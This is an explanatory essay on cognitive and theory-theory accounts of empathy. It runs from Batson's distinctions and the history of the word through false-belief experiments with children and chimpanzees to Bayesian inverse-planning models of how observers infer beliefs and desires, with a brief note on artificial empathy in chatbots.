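# Cognitive and Theory-Theory Accounts of Empathy, and Their Application to Artificial Systems

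## What it means to treat empathy as reading people and responding well

Empathy is the general name for knowing, sharing or caring about what another person thinks and feels. Cognitive accounts emphasise the knowing, and define empathy as working out someone's state of mind and responding to it appropriately. The theory-theory is one explanation of how people work out what others think and feel. It holds that they apply a body of knowledge about how minds work. Philosophers and psychologists developed these ideas for human beings, and researchers now use much of the same vocabulary for chatbots and robots.

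The word "empathy" causes confusion because it has several meanings. The psychologist C. Daniel Batson (2011), in *These Things Called Empathy*, distinguishes them using the example of lunch with a friend. The friend is quiet, low and distracted. Eventually she starts to talk, then to cry. Her employer is downsizing, and she has just learned that she is losing her job. She says she is not angry, but she is hurt and a bit scared. The listener feels very sorry for her and says so. But the listener has also heard talk of job cuts at their own workplace, grows uneasy at the sight of her, and feels a flash of relief that it happened to someone else.

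This example mixes at least four different states. One is cognitive empathy, which means knowing or correctly inferring what another person thinks and feels, however one comes by the knowledge. The listener knows that the friend is hurt and scared because she has said so. Psychologists measure such knowledge as empathic accuracy, or how closely an observer's reading matches the other person's own report. Batson notes a weakness in that standard, since people can be wrong about themselves. The friend may be angry without realizing it.

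Affective empathy is feeling an emotion like hers because she has it, while being aware that it is hers. The listener would then be hurt and afraid along with her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy* entry uses the awareness that the emotion is someone else's to separate empathy proper from emotional contagion, in which people pick up a mood from those around them, as in a panicking crowd, and feel it as their own. The entry also describes stricter accounts, which require the shared emotion to be about the same thing. On these accounts, a listener who becomes frightened about layoffs at their own firm does not share the friend's fear, even though the two fears are much alike.

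Empathic concern, which many writers call sympathy or compassion, is caring about another person's welfare for that person's sake. The listener's sorrow is an example, even though it differs from the friend's fear. Batson requires only that the listener feel bad when things go badly for the friend and good when they go well.

A third feeling, personal distress, is the unease of watching someone else suffer. It is a feeling about oneself, even though another person caused it. Batson distinguishes the three feelings with prepositions: one can be distressed *as* the other person is, distressed *for* her, or distressed *by* her state.

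### Two questions and eight senses

Batson attributes the confusion to researchers using "empathy" to answer two different questions. The first is how a person can know what someone else is thinking and feeling. The second is what leads a person to respond with sensitivity and care to someone else's suffering. Philosophers, cognitive scientists and researchers in child development have mostly worked on the first. They use "theory of mind" to mean the capacity to attribute beliefs, desires and feelings to others, whatever mechanism produces it. Social psychologists and moral philosophers have taken up the second question to explain why people help others.

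Batson lists eight psychological states that are called empathy. He says they are separate states rather than parts of one larger thing, and each can occur without the others.

| Sense of "empathy" | At the lunch | Place in Batson's two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing another's state | Knowing that she is hurt and scared | What the question about knowledge seeks to explain |
| Matching another's posture or neural response | Crying when she cries | Possible source of knowledge |
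| Feeling as another feels | Being hurt and afraid too | Possible source of knowledge |
| Projecting oneself into a situation | Picturing what it is to be a young woman with this news | Possible source of knowledge |
| Imagining how the other thinks and feels | Picturing how this friend, with her character and wishes, takes it | Possible source of knowledge; also a common way to induce concern |
| Imagining how one would feel oneself | Picturing the loss of one's own job | Possible source of knowledge; also tends to stir up distress |
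| Distress at another's suffering | Growing uneasy at the sight of her | Reaction to knowledge |
| Feeling for the other | Being sorry for her | Reaction to knowledge, and the usual answer to the question about care |

According to *The Nature of Empathy*, by Spaulding, Svetlova and Read, the theory-theory holds that an observer infers another person's mental states from what she knows about people in general and about the situation. Its main rival, simulation theory, holds that she re-creates the other person's state in her own mind and then attributes the result to the other person. Both theories concern how the observer knows the other person's state, and neither, as it stands, addresses whether she will care.

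Batson's example suggests that properly understanding what a friend is going through does not guarantee caring about them. The listener knows that the friend is hurt and scared, and feels sorrow, unease and relief as a result. Something besides that knowledge must determine which feeling prevails.

Whether a person responds to suffering mainly with distress or with sympathy makes a practical difference. Batson interprets the evidence as showing that personal distress does motivate people to help, but in order to end their own discomfort. They may instead change the subject or leave early if that is easier. He cites a 1995 study by Milner, Halsey and Fultz of mothers listening to a crying infant. Those at high risk of physically abusing a child more often reported distress, while those at low risk reported more sympathy and compassion. These are self-reports from two groups that surely differ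 in other ways, so the study cannot show that distress causes abuse. It does show that being upset by a child's suffering is not a sign that someone is inclined to look after the child.

More imaginative effort doesn't always help, either. A listener who pictures losing their own job may get a vivid sense of what the friend is facing, which can be useful when her situation is unfamiliar. When the situation is already clear, Batson thinks this is likely to backfire, because listeners end up worrying about themselves. He makes the same point about catching feelings. A passenger who picks up other people's nervousness on a rough flight, and then focuses on their own nervousness, will feel less for the others.

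The listener can also be concerned about the friend but mistaken about what is wrong, in which case any help is likely to be the wrong kind. The two questions are still connected, because feeling concern for someone requires some belief about how they are doing, even if that belief is incorrect. But a cognitive account that explains only how we know what others feel still has to explain why we respond with concern.

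### How the word changed its meaning

Before the twentieth century, English writers discussed most of this as "sympathy". David Hume wrote that human minds are mirrors to one another, and Adam Smith described imagining oneself in another's situation as "changing places in fancy". "Empathy" is a translation of the German *Einfühlung*, or "feeling into", which *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* (Howcroft, Benford and colleagues, 2026) traces to the philosopher Robert Vischer in 1873. In the theory of art, *Einfühlung* described how a viewer projects feelings into a painted landscape or a statue and then finds them there.

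The psychologist Theodor Lipps extended the idea from art to people. On his account, seeing an angry face triggers an inner tendency to imitate it, and the imitation makes the observer feel some of the anger. Because the observer does not notice the imitation, the anger seems to be in the face. Lipps offered this as a replacement for an older view that philosophers associate with John Stuart Mill, on which people reason by analogy from their own case: when I behave like that, I am angry; she is behaving like that, and she is similar to me; therefore she is angry. Lipps used the word to oppose the idea that people know other minds by inference, but the cognitive accounts now use it for that kind of inference.

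Edward Titchener, a psychologist at Cornell, put "empathy" into English in 1909. The historian Susan Lanzoni also credits James Ward at Cambridge with the translation. She finds that in Titchener's laboratory the word meant projecting imagined bodily movements, and the feelings that go with them, into an object, rather than understanding other minds. Howcroft and colleagues date the modern interpersonal sense to the late 1940s, when social psychologists took up the word. Specialists probably used it in that sense earlier, since Batson reports that the philosopher George Herbert Mead used "empathy" in 1934 for imagining oneself in another's role. In 1935 the psychoanalyst Theodor Reik was already complaining that the concept had come to mean so much that it was beginning to mean nothing.

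Two definitions from 1969 show how far views of empathy had diverged. Robert Hogan defined it as "the intellectual or imaginative apprehension of another's condition or state of mind", which leaves out feeling. Ezra Stotland defined it as an emotional reaction to the perception that someone else is having, or is about to have, an emotion. Stotland's definition doesn't require the perception to be accurate, and it is broad enough to include envy and delight at another's misfortune.

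Hogan's wording gave psychologists something they could test, because apprehension can be right or wrong, but his own instrument did not test it very well. Baron-Cohen and Wheelwright (2004), in *The Empathy Quotient*, point out that later analysis of its 64 items found four largely unrelated factors. Only one of them, sensitivity, has much to do with empathy; the others are social self-confidence, an even temper and nonconformity.

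### Two definitions, one with an emotion in it

Baron-Cohen and Wheelwright, who study autism at Cambridge, wanted a definition that fit both cognitive and affective accounts of empathy. They describe empathizing as "the drive to identify another's mental state and to respond with an appropriate emotion". In a later paper, Wheelwright and colleagues (2006) explain the choice of "drive" over "ability", but grant that empathy may be a mix of the two, since people's ability in an area tends to reflect the strength of their drive in it.

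The emotion can differ from the other person's, so pity or concern for someone who is sad is enough. Baron-Cohen and Wheelwright rule out inappropriate emotions, such as pleasure at another's pain. They give the example of walking past a homeless person in winter. A passer-by who feels pity has empathised, even without any wish to help. One who also wants to help has sympathised, even if he walks on because the task looks hopeless. One who only feels glad of a warm home and a full refrigerator has done neither. By the same reasoning, the flash of relief at the lunch is not empathy, though it rests on an accurate reading of the friend's news. Baron-Cohen and Wheelwright admit that deciding which emotions are appropriate is not straightforward.

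Medicine mostly takes a different view of empathy. Hojat, DeSantis and colleagues (2018), in *The Jefferson Scale of Empathy*, define empathy in patient care as a predominantly cognitive attribute that consists of understanding the patient's pain and suffering (rather than feeling it), a capacity to communicate that understanding, and an intention to help. Mercer and Reynolds (2002), in *Empathy and quality of care*, add that the clinician should check the understanding with the patient and then act on it helpfully. A clinician talking to the friend might say that she sounds more hurt than angry, and frightened about what comes next, and then wait to see whether she agrees. If she does, the clinician has communicated and checked their understanding, whatever they feel themselves. Batson explains that professionals emphasise understanding because they cannot treat a need they have failed to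 recognise, and because strong emotion, including concern, can interfere with treatment.

Unlike the Cambridge definition, the clinical one does not require an emotion. It still includes care, because Hojat and colleagues count the intention to help, which is a motive, as part of empathy itself.

Some clinical definitions of empathy include feeling. *Empathy in patient care* quotes a definition that requires the clinician to observe the patient's emotions, feel them, and respond to them. *Patient and Practitioner Perspectives on the Definition and Measurement of Therapeutic Empathy* cites a review of 39 definitions that found six common components, including feeling something in response to what one has understood.

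The instruments are also less purely cognitive than the definition they are based on. When Hojat and colleagues gave their 20-item questionnaire to 6,009 first-year students at American colleges of osteopathic medicine, the answers fell into three groups, one of which they labelled "Compassionate Care". In earlier work, scores on the questionnaire correlated moderately with scores on a standard measure of empathic concern. Their best-known result is that diabetic patients of high-scoring physicians had their disease under better control. This is a correlation, and any benefit could have come from the physicians' understanding or from the concern that tends to accompany it.

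Baron-Cohen and Wheelwright had the same difficulty when they tried to sort the items of their own questionnaire into cognitive and affective ones. They gave up because cognition and affect occur together in most instances of empathy. This need not contradict Batson, since states can be distinct even if they usually occur together and only unusual cases separate them.

### The trouble with "cognitive empathy"

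According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the term "cognitive empathy" may mislead because it often covers any knowledge of another's mental state, however it was acquired. In the entry's example, a person hears that a woman has been diagnosed with depression and concludes, from knowing what depression is, that she feels sad. This counts as cognitive empathy, yet most people associate empathy with knowing somehow from the inside what another is going through, and this person has only made a deduction from a fact about an illness. Someone in the personnel office who has never met Batson's friend could likewise infer the friend's feelings from the list of redundancies. Usage is also inconsistent, since Batson finds one author using "cognitive empathy" to mean imagining oneself in the other's place, which is a particular method rather than knowledge in general.

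The complaint is fair as a point about ordinary English, but it does not show that the person with the diagnosis is wrong about the woman, or that knowledge from the inside would have been more accurate. Theory-theorists and their rivals disagree about whether it would be, and defining empathy as requiring an inside view would settle that substantive question in advance. This is a good reason to keep the broad sense, as long as nobody takes the word "empathy" to imply warmth, which the definition leaves out.

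Howcroft and colleagues counted preprints in a large computer-science archive whose titles or abstracts mention empathy, and found 2 in 2015 and 328 in 2025. Artificial empathy usually means a machine's ability to detect people's states and produce replies that look or work like empathy, with no claim that the machine feels anything. Howcroft and colleagues use the term only for the outward expression, and call the processing behind it computational empathy. A chatbot that correctly told Batson's friend she was more hurt than angry would meet the clinical definition's other requirements, but it is unclear whether it would have the intention to help that the definition also requires. Under Baron-Cohen and Wheelwright's definition, it would have taken only the first step unless it also felt something, however kind its wording.

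## The theory-theory: understanding minds by applying a theory of them

The listener at Batson's lunch can see the friend's tears and hear her words, but cannot see her fear. According to the theory-theory, the listener infers the fear as a hidden cause, much as a doctor infers an infection from a rash and a fever. That inference takes general knowledge about what frightens people, what frightened people do, and which other feelings tend to come with fear. Theory-theorists call this knowledge a theory because people use it the way scientists use their theories, assuming that unobservable things exist in order to explain and predict what anyone can observe.

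### Sellars and Lewis

In 1956, the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars suggested that people acquire a "folk" theory of the mind from their culture, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory of Mind* entry explains. He did not think they first learn about mental states by looking inward. Sellars made the case with a story known as the myth of Jones. Tripodi's *Revisiting the Myth of Jones* restates it as an argument about imaginary ancestors who think, act, talk and can discuss what words mean, but have no concept of a thought as an event inside a person. They would acquire the concept if they learned the right theory and were trained to use it. In the story, a genius called Jones supplies the theory. He explains his neighbours' behaviour by supposing that silent episodes resembling speech go on inside them, then teaches them to report such episodes in themselves. The story illustrates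 how a concept can begin as part of a theory and later become something people apply to themselves without effort.

To describe what the theory contains, Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, proposed collecting all the platitudes about how mental states, sensory stimuli and bodily movements cause one another, and keeping only those that everyone knows and knows that everyone else knows. Many of them would have the same form: a person in a certain combination of mental states, who receives a certain stimulus, tends with some probability to go into certain other mental states and to behave in certain ways. Others would classify one mental state as a kind of another, as in "toothache is a kind of pain".

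Lewis also thought that these platitudes give mental words their meaning. He compared them to a detective's speech in the drawing room of a country house. X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr. Body, the detective begins; Y set a bomb in the attic, X met Z in the billiard room, and so on. Nobody has told the audience who X is, but by the end they know what X must have done. In symbols, the whole story is a sentence T[**t**], where **t** stands for the list of new names. Replacing the names with variables gives T[**x**], and the names refer to the only set of people who make it true:

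**t** = the unique **x** such that T[**x**]

Fear, on this account, is whatever state has the causes and effects that common sense assigns to fear.

Lewis holds that a theory can contain mistakes and still be about real things, just as a detective can get the time of the bomb wrong and still identify the murderers. Common-sense psychology can therefore be wrong in places and still be about real fears and beliefs. Other philosophers, the eliminative materialists, judged it so defective that they expected us to conclude that beliefs, like witches and phlogiston, do not exist.

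Lewis's platitudes are things that people would recognise if they heard them. But most psychologists who adopted the theory-theory have meant tacit knowledge that works quickly and outside awareness, like a speaker's knowledge of grammar. A listener who never notices making an inference is therefore not a counterexample to the theory. But this makes the theory-theory harder to test, because researchers cannot simply ask people what their theory is.

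### The inference about the friend

At the start of the lunch, the friend is quiet and distracted. The listener applies a generalisation about behaviour and its causes, that people who withdraw like this usually have something on their mind. A listener who instead believes that people go quiet when they are annoyed with their company will conclude that they have offended the friend, and may apologise.

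Then the friend tells the listener about her job. People generally believe news from someone in a position to know, so the listener infers that the friend believes the job is gone. The listener could be wrong, since people do not always absorb bad news at once, and the friend may still half expect to keep the job. The listener must also keep the friend's belief separate from the facts. Suppose the listener had heard that morning that the firm had dropped its plans. The friend would still be frightened, and a listener who assumed that people believe whatever is true would not understand why she was crying.

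To explain the tears, the listener needs to know what she wants as well as what she believes. People generally want to keep their jobs, but if she had been hoping to leave with a pay-off, the same news would have been a relief.

The listener can now infer the friend's feelings from generalisations about people. People who expect to lose something they need, and cannot see how to replace it, tend to be afraid. People also tend to be hurt when an organisation they have served decides it can do without them. Not everyone who loses a job is angry, though it is easy to assume so. A listener who makes this generalisation will think the friend is hiding her anger when she denies it, and will start insulting her employer when she wanted to talk about the rent.

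Even taking her at her word relies on the generalisation that people know what they feel and tell their friends. That generalisation fails if, as Batson suggests, she is angry without realising it. Finally, the listener has to work out what she wants from the conversation. Frightened people often want company before solutions, and a listener who assumes the reverse may start listing job vacancies while she is still crying.

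Each step depends on the one before, so an early mistake can make every later step wrong. Each generalisation is also only usually true, which is why later researchers modelled this reasoning probabilistically.

### From a chimpanzee to the false-belief task

The phrase "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff's (1978) research on chimpanzees. They called a system of inferences about mental states a theory because nobody can observe the states directly and because the system can be used to predict what others will do. They did not expect the theory to be elegant or even accurate, and they predicted that it would contain systematic errors.

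The subject, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee named Sarah, watched short videotapes of a man trying to reach bananas and then chose between two photographs, one of which showed a solution. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors came on a problem that involved removing heavy cement blocks from a box.

Premack and Woodruff considered a rival explanation, which they called "empathy". Sarah may have put herself in the man's place and picked what she would have done, which is close to what philosophers now call simulation. If so, her choices should not depend on who the man was. To test this, they filmed the problems with two actors: Keith, her favourite trainer, and "Bill", for whom she had never shown any affection. Sarah could choose between a good outcome and a bad one, such as the man falling over the box. She chose the good outcome in all eight trials for Keith, but in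 two of eight for Bill. Some of this difference reflected a liking for particular photographs. When the researchers controlled for that, she still chose a bad outcome for Bill in ten of twelve trials, and nine of those ten outcomes were relevant to the problem he was facing.

These results come from one animal and suggest that Sarah understood what the actor was trying to do more than what he knew. Another test compared an adult with a four-year-old child to see whether Sarah expected them to differ in ability. She mostly chose the correct solution for both. Premack and Woodruff called the outcome indeterminate because they later realised that children of about that age could do all the tasks.

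Tests like these had a more general problem. As Bloom and German (2000) recount, the philosopher Daniel Dennett and others pointed out that an observer can often predict what someone will do by looking only at the world. If there is chocolate in the basket and a hungry person is looking for food, the observer may expect them to try the basket simply because the chocolate is there. A test can show that the observer is thinking about the other person's belief only if that belief is false.

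The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science credits the chimpanzee paper with prompting psychologists to ask when children acquire a theory of mind. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner answered in 1983 with an experiment on children aged three to nine. In its best-known story, a boy called Maxi puts chocolate in a cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to another cupboard. The child being tested then has to show where Maxi will look when he comes back.

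PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* entry reproduces the results. Each child saw two such stories and passed only by pointing to the original place in both. None of the three-to-four-year-olds passed, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine. A child guessing between two places would pass about a quarter of the time, so the youngest children were probably not guessing. They seem to have expected Maxi to look where the chocolate really was. Among the four-to-six-year-olds, only about 20% of those who went wrong had forgotten where the object started out, so forgetting does not explain most of their errors.

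Psychologists have since run dozens of versions of the task, and children typically begin to pass at around four.

### What infants' eye movements show

A three-year-old might understand Maxi's belief and still fail the task, because it also requires following a story, understanding a question and holding back the obvious answer. Researchers therefore devised tests that don't require answering a question. In some, which *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* describes, the child fetches an object or helps to open a box. In others, the child only watches, and researchers record whether she looks longer at an event that should surprise her, or where she looks just before someone acts.

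In 2005, Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported looking times suggesting that 15-month-old infants expect people to act on false beliefs. Another team reported similar results at 13 months. In 2007, Southgate, Senju and Csibra reported that two-year-olds looked in advance to where a mistaken person would search. If these findings were right, children understood false beliefs two or three years before they could pass Wimmer and Perner's task.

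Even if the looking patterns are real, infants may not need the concept of belief to produce them. They could be using a rule about behaviour, such as "people look for things where they last saw them". *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* describes other possibilities. One is that infants "register" another person's belief without connecting it to the person's other mental states. Another is that they follow someone else's point of view but do not yet contrast it with their own.

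Pupil-dilation evidence in *Altercentric Memory Error at 9 Months* fits the last possibility. When another person had a false belief about where an object was, nine-month-olds' memory of its location erred towards that belief, while eighteen-month-olds remembered the real location. (The effect in the older group lasted less than a second and disappeared in the average over the five seconds the researchers analysed.) An infant who takes on someone else's mistake is affected by that person's mind but has not yet worked out that the person is mistaken.

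Researchers have also had trouble reproducing the original findings. *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* (2021) concluded that the 2007 method does not reliably get two-year-olds to predict actions, so it cannot show whether they understand false beliefs. Kaltefleiter (2022) tested children on two kinds of false-belief trial. They scored above chance on one and below chance on the other, though children tracking beliefs should do well on both. *Evaluative contexts facilitate implicit mentalizing* reports similarly uneven results from earlier replications, although it defends using the method with adults.

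The largest test comes from ManyBabies, a consortium of infant laboratories. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 703 adults and 521 toddlers could tell someone who knows a fact from someone who is ignorant of it, which is easier than understanding false belief. The adults' anticipatory looks distinguished the two, but the toddlers' looks did not do so as predicted, although toddlers in the pilot studies had anticipated actions from a person's goal. The study is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, but Baillargeon co-wrote it, so it is not simply the work of sceptics. It leaves open whether the toddlers lacked the ability or the test failed to detect it.

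Larger samples may not resolve this. In *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) point out that a baby may look longer out of surprise, interest, confusion or preference, and that the tasks rarely distinguish between them.

Some evidence still favours early understanding. Woo (2022), in *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs*, found that toddlers evaluated characters by their intentions, even when a false belief about a toy's location made a helpful act fail. The study used a different measure, so the failed looking studies do not refute it. But when 37 laboratories tested a prediction from the same line of research, that infants prefer helpful characters to antisocial ones, the results did not support it, as McMillan and colleagues report.

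### Do children revise the theory or grow into it?

Theory-theorists disagree about where the theory comes from. Alison Gopnik and Andrew Meltzoff argue that children acquire it much as scientists acquire theirs. The children make predictions, notice failures, patch the theory, and replace it when too much evidence counts against it. Henry Wellman applies this to the change at around four. He argues that younger children have a "copy" theory, in which beliefs simply reflect the world. That theory can't explain why Maxi searches an empty cupboard. Older children, he argues, have a "representational" theory, in which a mind can get the world wrong and the person will act on the error.

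Alan Leslie and Simon Baron-Cohen instead regard the core of the theory as innate, and the philosopher Peter Carruthers has also defended a modular view. Leslie proposes a specialised mechanism that takes in people's behaviour and produces descriptions with four parts: a person, an attitude, the thing it concerns, and its content. "Mother pretends, of this banana, that it is a telephone" and "Maxi believes, of the chocolate, that it is in the first cupboard" both have this structure. He thinks the mechanism is working by about 18 months of age, because toddlers can already understand pretence then. In his view, they fail the false-belief task because the mechanism attributes true beliefs by default, and the self-control needed to override the default develops later.

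If children come to understand minds by revising a theory, their understanding should advance through stages, each with characteristic errors, at a pace that depends on the evidence they encounter. If the understanding comes from a maturing module instead, it should appear early and on a similar schedule everywhere, and failures on verbal tasks should come from the tasks' other demands. An impairment should also be able to affect the understanding of minds while leaving similar reasoning intact.

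The rise in pass rates between ages three and six fits the revision account, but a gradual improvement in self-control would produce much the same curve. Children's errors about themselves are more informative. Gopnik and Janet Astington showed children a Smarties tube, let them discover that it held a pencil, and asked what a friend would think was inside and what they themselves had thought before it was opened. Children who answered one question correctly tended to answer the other correctly, as one would expect if they apply the same theory to themselves and other people. This does not rule out a module, however, since Carruthers argues that people use a single mindreading system for themselves and others. Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich cite evidence against the parallel, including a study in which children could attribute knowledge and ignorance to themselves before they could do so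 to others.

The best evidence for a specialised mechanism comes from comparing beliefs with photographs. A photograph of a room, like Maxi's belief, can become out of date when someone moves an object. Three-year-olds tend to fail both kinds of test, but autistic children often pass the photograph test and fail the belief test. Brain scans of people doing the two tasks show that the right temporo-parietal junction is active for false beliefs but not for outdated photographs. Critics dispute what these findings show. A region could also become specialised through practice, as happens when people learn to read, so specialisation in adults would not prove that the mechanism is innate.

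The infant studies were once the most direct support for the modular account, but failed replications have weakened that support considerably. The claim of competence at 18 months now relies more heavily on pretend play, and a child may be able to follow a pretence without understanding that people can be mistaken. Infants may still have a concept of belief, since the failed replications do not show that they lack one. The evidence best fits a mixed view, in which infants start with some capacity to recognise goals and children build much of their understanding of belief later.

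People can improve their empathy by revising their theory of other minds. A listener who learns that some people go quiet when frightened will be better able to recognize fear in a quiet friend.

### Understanding people unlike oneself

The theory-theory is most convincing when the observer and the other person are very different. A listener with inherited wealth may never have worried about rent, but can know that losing a salary frightens people who depend on it. Someone who would have been glad to leave the same job can still understand that the friend is not. Neither has to share her feeling or have felt anything like it before, because they can draw on general knowledge about people.

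Imagining yourself in another person's place still requires knowledge about that person. Premack and Woodruff observe in a note that a chimpanzee could put itself in the place of a three-year-old child only if it knew what a three-year-old knows. Simulation theorists disagree about how much knowledge such imagining requires, but it must require some whenever the two people differ in a relevant way.

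The theory-theory also accounts for certain mistakes. Nichols and Stich describe experiments in which people consistently mispredict what others will do. People who rely on a theory with a gap in it should make the same mistake repeatedly. Such consistent mistakes are harder to explain if people predict others by running a similar mind on similar inputs.

People seem to make such mistakes about themselves as well. Richard Nisbett and Nancy Bellows asked participants to report their own reactions, and asked observers who had only a general description of the situation to predict those reactions. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the observers' predictions matched the participants' reports and were just as inaccurate. Both groups apparently relied on the same assumptions about people. This makes Batson's doubt about empathic accuracy more serious. If the friend and the listener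 both believe that decent people don't get angry over a redundancy, they may agree that the friend is not angry when she is.

None of this explains why the listener would care. The theory may well include generalisations about caring, such as that people comfort their friends, but someone can use these to predict kindness without being kind. Wimmer and Perner also asked children what the boy in their stories would say about the chocolate if he wanted to deceive a rival or inform a friend. Of the children who had understood his false belief, 85% also saw that he would send the friend to the place where he thought the chocolate was, and the rival to the other place. His belief was the same in both cases, and only his intention differed.

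Sarah seems to have understood what Bill wanted as well as she understood what Keith wanted, and she used that understanding to pick the photographs in which Bill failed. Premack and Woodruff added in her defence that choosing a picture of an accident is not the same as causing one.

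## How beliefs, wishes and feelings are inferred from evidence

The generalisations that people apply to one another often conflict. People who say they are fine usually are. People who have just lost their jobs usually aren't. A listener who hears "I'm fine" from someone who has just lost her job has to weigh one generalisation against the other, and psychologists have modelled that weighing with Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory:

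P(state | evidence) ∝ P(evidence | state) × P(state)

P(state), the prior, is how probable the observer considers a state of mind before seeing the evidence. P(evidence | state), the likelihood, is how probable the evidence would be if the person really were in that state. The observer multiplies the two for every state under consideration, then scales the results so that they add up to one. (The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to".)

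### The friend says she is fine

Suppose the listener at Batson's lunch already knows about the redundancy and asks the friend how she is. The numbers in this example are invented, and it allows only two feelings, sad or content, to keep the arithmetic short. Given the news, the listener initially puts the probability that she is sad at 0.7 and that she is content at 0.3.

A woman says "I'm fine" in a flat voice. A content person would answer like that with probability 0.6 and a sad person with probability 0.4, since many sad people prefer not to discuss their sadness. She then looks away, which a content person would do with probability 0.1 and a sad person with probability 0.5.

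| | Weight for "sad" | Weight for "content" | Chance that she is sad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before she answers | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.70 |
| After "I'm fine" | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | 0.28 / 0.46 ≈ 0.61 |
| After she looks away | 0.28 × 0.5 = 0.14 | 0.18 × 0.1 = 0.018 | 0.14 / 0.158 ≈ 0.89 |

Her words make sadness only slightly less probable, because sad people say them nearly as often as content people do. Looking away is stronger evidence of sadness, because a sad person is five times as likely to do it as a content one.

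The conclusion also depends on how likely the listener thought sadness was to begin with. A listener who knew that she had been hoping to leave with a pay-off might start with a 0.3 chance that she is sad, and the same answer and glance would raise it to 0.59. Two people can therefore see and hear the same things, disagree about how she feels, and both be reasoning correctly.

The last row of the table assumes independence, meaning that once her state is fixed, answering flatly makes her neither more nor less likely to look away. That could easily be false. Perhaps the content people who answer flatly are mostly shy, and shy people look away 40% of the time. The weight for "content" is then 0.18 × 0.4 = 0.072, and the chance that she is sad is 0.66, not 0.89. A listener who counts two signs of shyness as two separate signs of sadness will be much too confident that she is sad.

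Bayes' rule is a way to combine these numbers, but it doesn't specify where they come from. A listener has never counted how often sad people look away, and many situations are new.

### Reasoning backwards from actions

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed that observers infer goals from actions by assuming that people are rational, meaning that they generally choose efficient ways of getting what they want, given what they believe. An observer can then estimate how likely an action would be if someone had a particular goal, and use Bayes' rule to reason back from the action to the goal. Baker and his co-authors compare this to vision, which recovers a scene from an image and so reverses what computer graphics does when it produces an image from a description of a scene.

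In their models, every step an agent takes has a small cost until the agent reaches its goal. The value of a move is therefore higher the less it costs to reach the goal that way. The agent usually picks the best move, but not always:

P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

The agent almost always takes the shortest path when β is high and wanders when β is low. This allowance for error matters because people do take wrong turns, which an observer who expected perfect efficiency could not explain.

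In their first experiment, 16 people watched short animations of a dot crossing a grid. The researchers told them that the dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of three marked goals, A, B or C. A wall, sometimes with a gap, stood in the way. Each animation paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. There were 99 animations.

An alien that walks round a solid wall could be on its way to A or B. If the wall has a gap in it, B becomes less likely, because an alien going to B would have taken the short cut. The participants' ratings matched this reasoning even though the alien took the same path in both cases, so they were taking account of what it could have done but didn't.

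The best inverse-planning model, which allowed the alien to change its goal occasionally, correlated with people's average ratings at 0.97. A crude rule of thumb, which picks whichever goal the alien moved towards based only on its last move, correlated at 0.96, because most of the animations were easy. Their predictions differed when the last move fitted A and B equally well. If the alien had earlier ignored the gap, participants still rated A nearly twice as likely as B, as the inverse-planning model predicted, while the rule of thumb predicted about equal ratings.

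The rule of thumb did much worse in another experiment, in which 23 people saw an alien travel to its goal and then predicted its route from a new starting point. In some versions, the alien repeatedly made a detour through the same spot. A model that allowed for an intermediate goal, such as stopping for groceries on the way home, correlated with people's predictions at 0.96. The correlation was only 0.54 for both the rule of thumb and the changing-goal model, which had performed best in the first experiment. The changing-goal model did poorly because it interpreted the detours as changes of goal and predicted more such changes.

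The researchers therefore needed different assumptions about goals for different tasks. Inverse planning compares only the explanations an observer has already thought of. A listener who never considers that the friend might be relieved to lose her job cannot infer that she is, however much evidence there is.

### Beliefs as well as wishes

The 2009 models also assume that the agent knows everything about its surroundings, so they cannot explain why Maxi looks for his chocolate in an empty cupboard. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) dropped this assumption in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*.

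In their example, a hungry student is looking for a food truck. Three trucks come to his campus, one Korean, one Lebanese and one Mexican, but there are only two parking spots. When he leaves his office, he can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far one. He walks past the Korean truck and round the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one.

Observers judged that he wanted Mexican food most, then Korean, then Lebanese, and that he had probably expected to find the Mexican truck in the far spot. The Mexican truck never appears, so observers could not reach this answer just by looking at what he walked towards. They had to guess both what he wanted and what he believed, because each guess makes sense only with the other.

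The model makes both guesses together. For a single action, it multiplies four probabilities:

P(action | new belief, desire) × P(new belief | what he sees, old belief) × P(what he sees | situation) × P(old belief, desire, situation)

The rightmost term is the observer's prior over what the man might believe and want and what the state of the world might be. Moving left, the next term covers what he can see from where he is, and the one after that covers how a sensible person would update his beliefs on seeing it. The first term is the planning model described earlier. Under that model, he is unlikely to walk past the Korean truck unless he hopes for something better around the corner, and he is unlikely to come back if he likes Lebanese food more than Korean.

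In two experiments, Baker and his colleagues compared the model with three simpler models. In one, the agent's beliefs were always true. Another left out the effort of walking, and the third mapped movements directly to mental states using fitted associations such as "he wants what he moves towards". They report that the full model accurately matched people's judgements, and that the true-belief version could not make the joint inferences about beliefs, desires and the world.

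An observer can use the same reasoning to learn about the world. If the student goes round the building and stays there, an observer who cannot see the far parking spot can infer that the student has probably found a truck he likes better than the Korean one. Someone who has not heard about the redundancies can infer from the friend's tears that something has happened to her.

Experiments in which people watch someone choose between food trucks are very different from lunch with a friend, where most of the evidence is talk. In *Quantitative mental state attributions in language understanding*, Jara-Ettinger and Rubio-Fernández (2021) came a little closer to conversation. They found that people also make graded inferences about mental states from simple referring expressions, the phrases a speaker uses to pick something out. For example, someone who asks for "the big mug" probably believes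 there is a smaller one.

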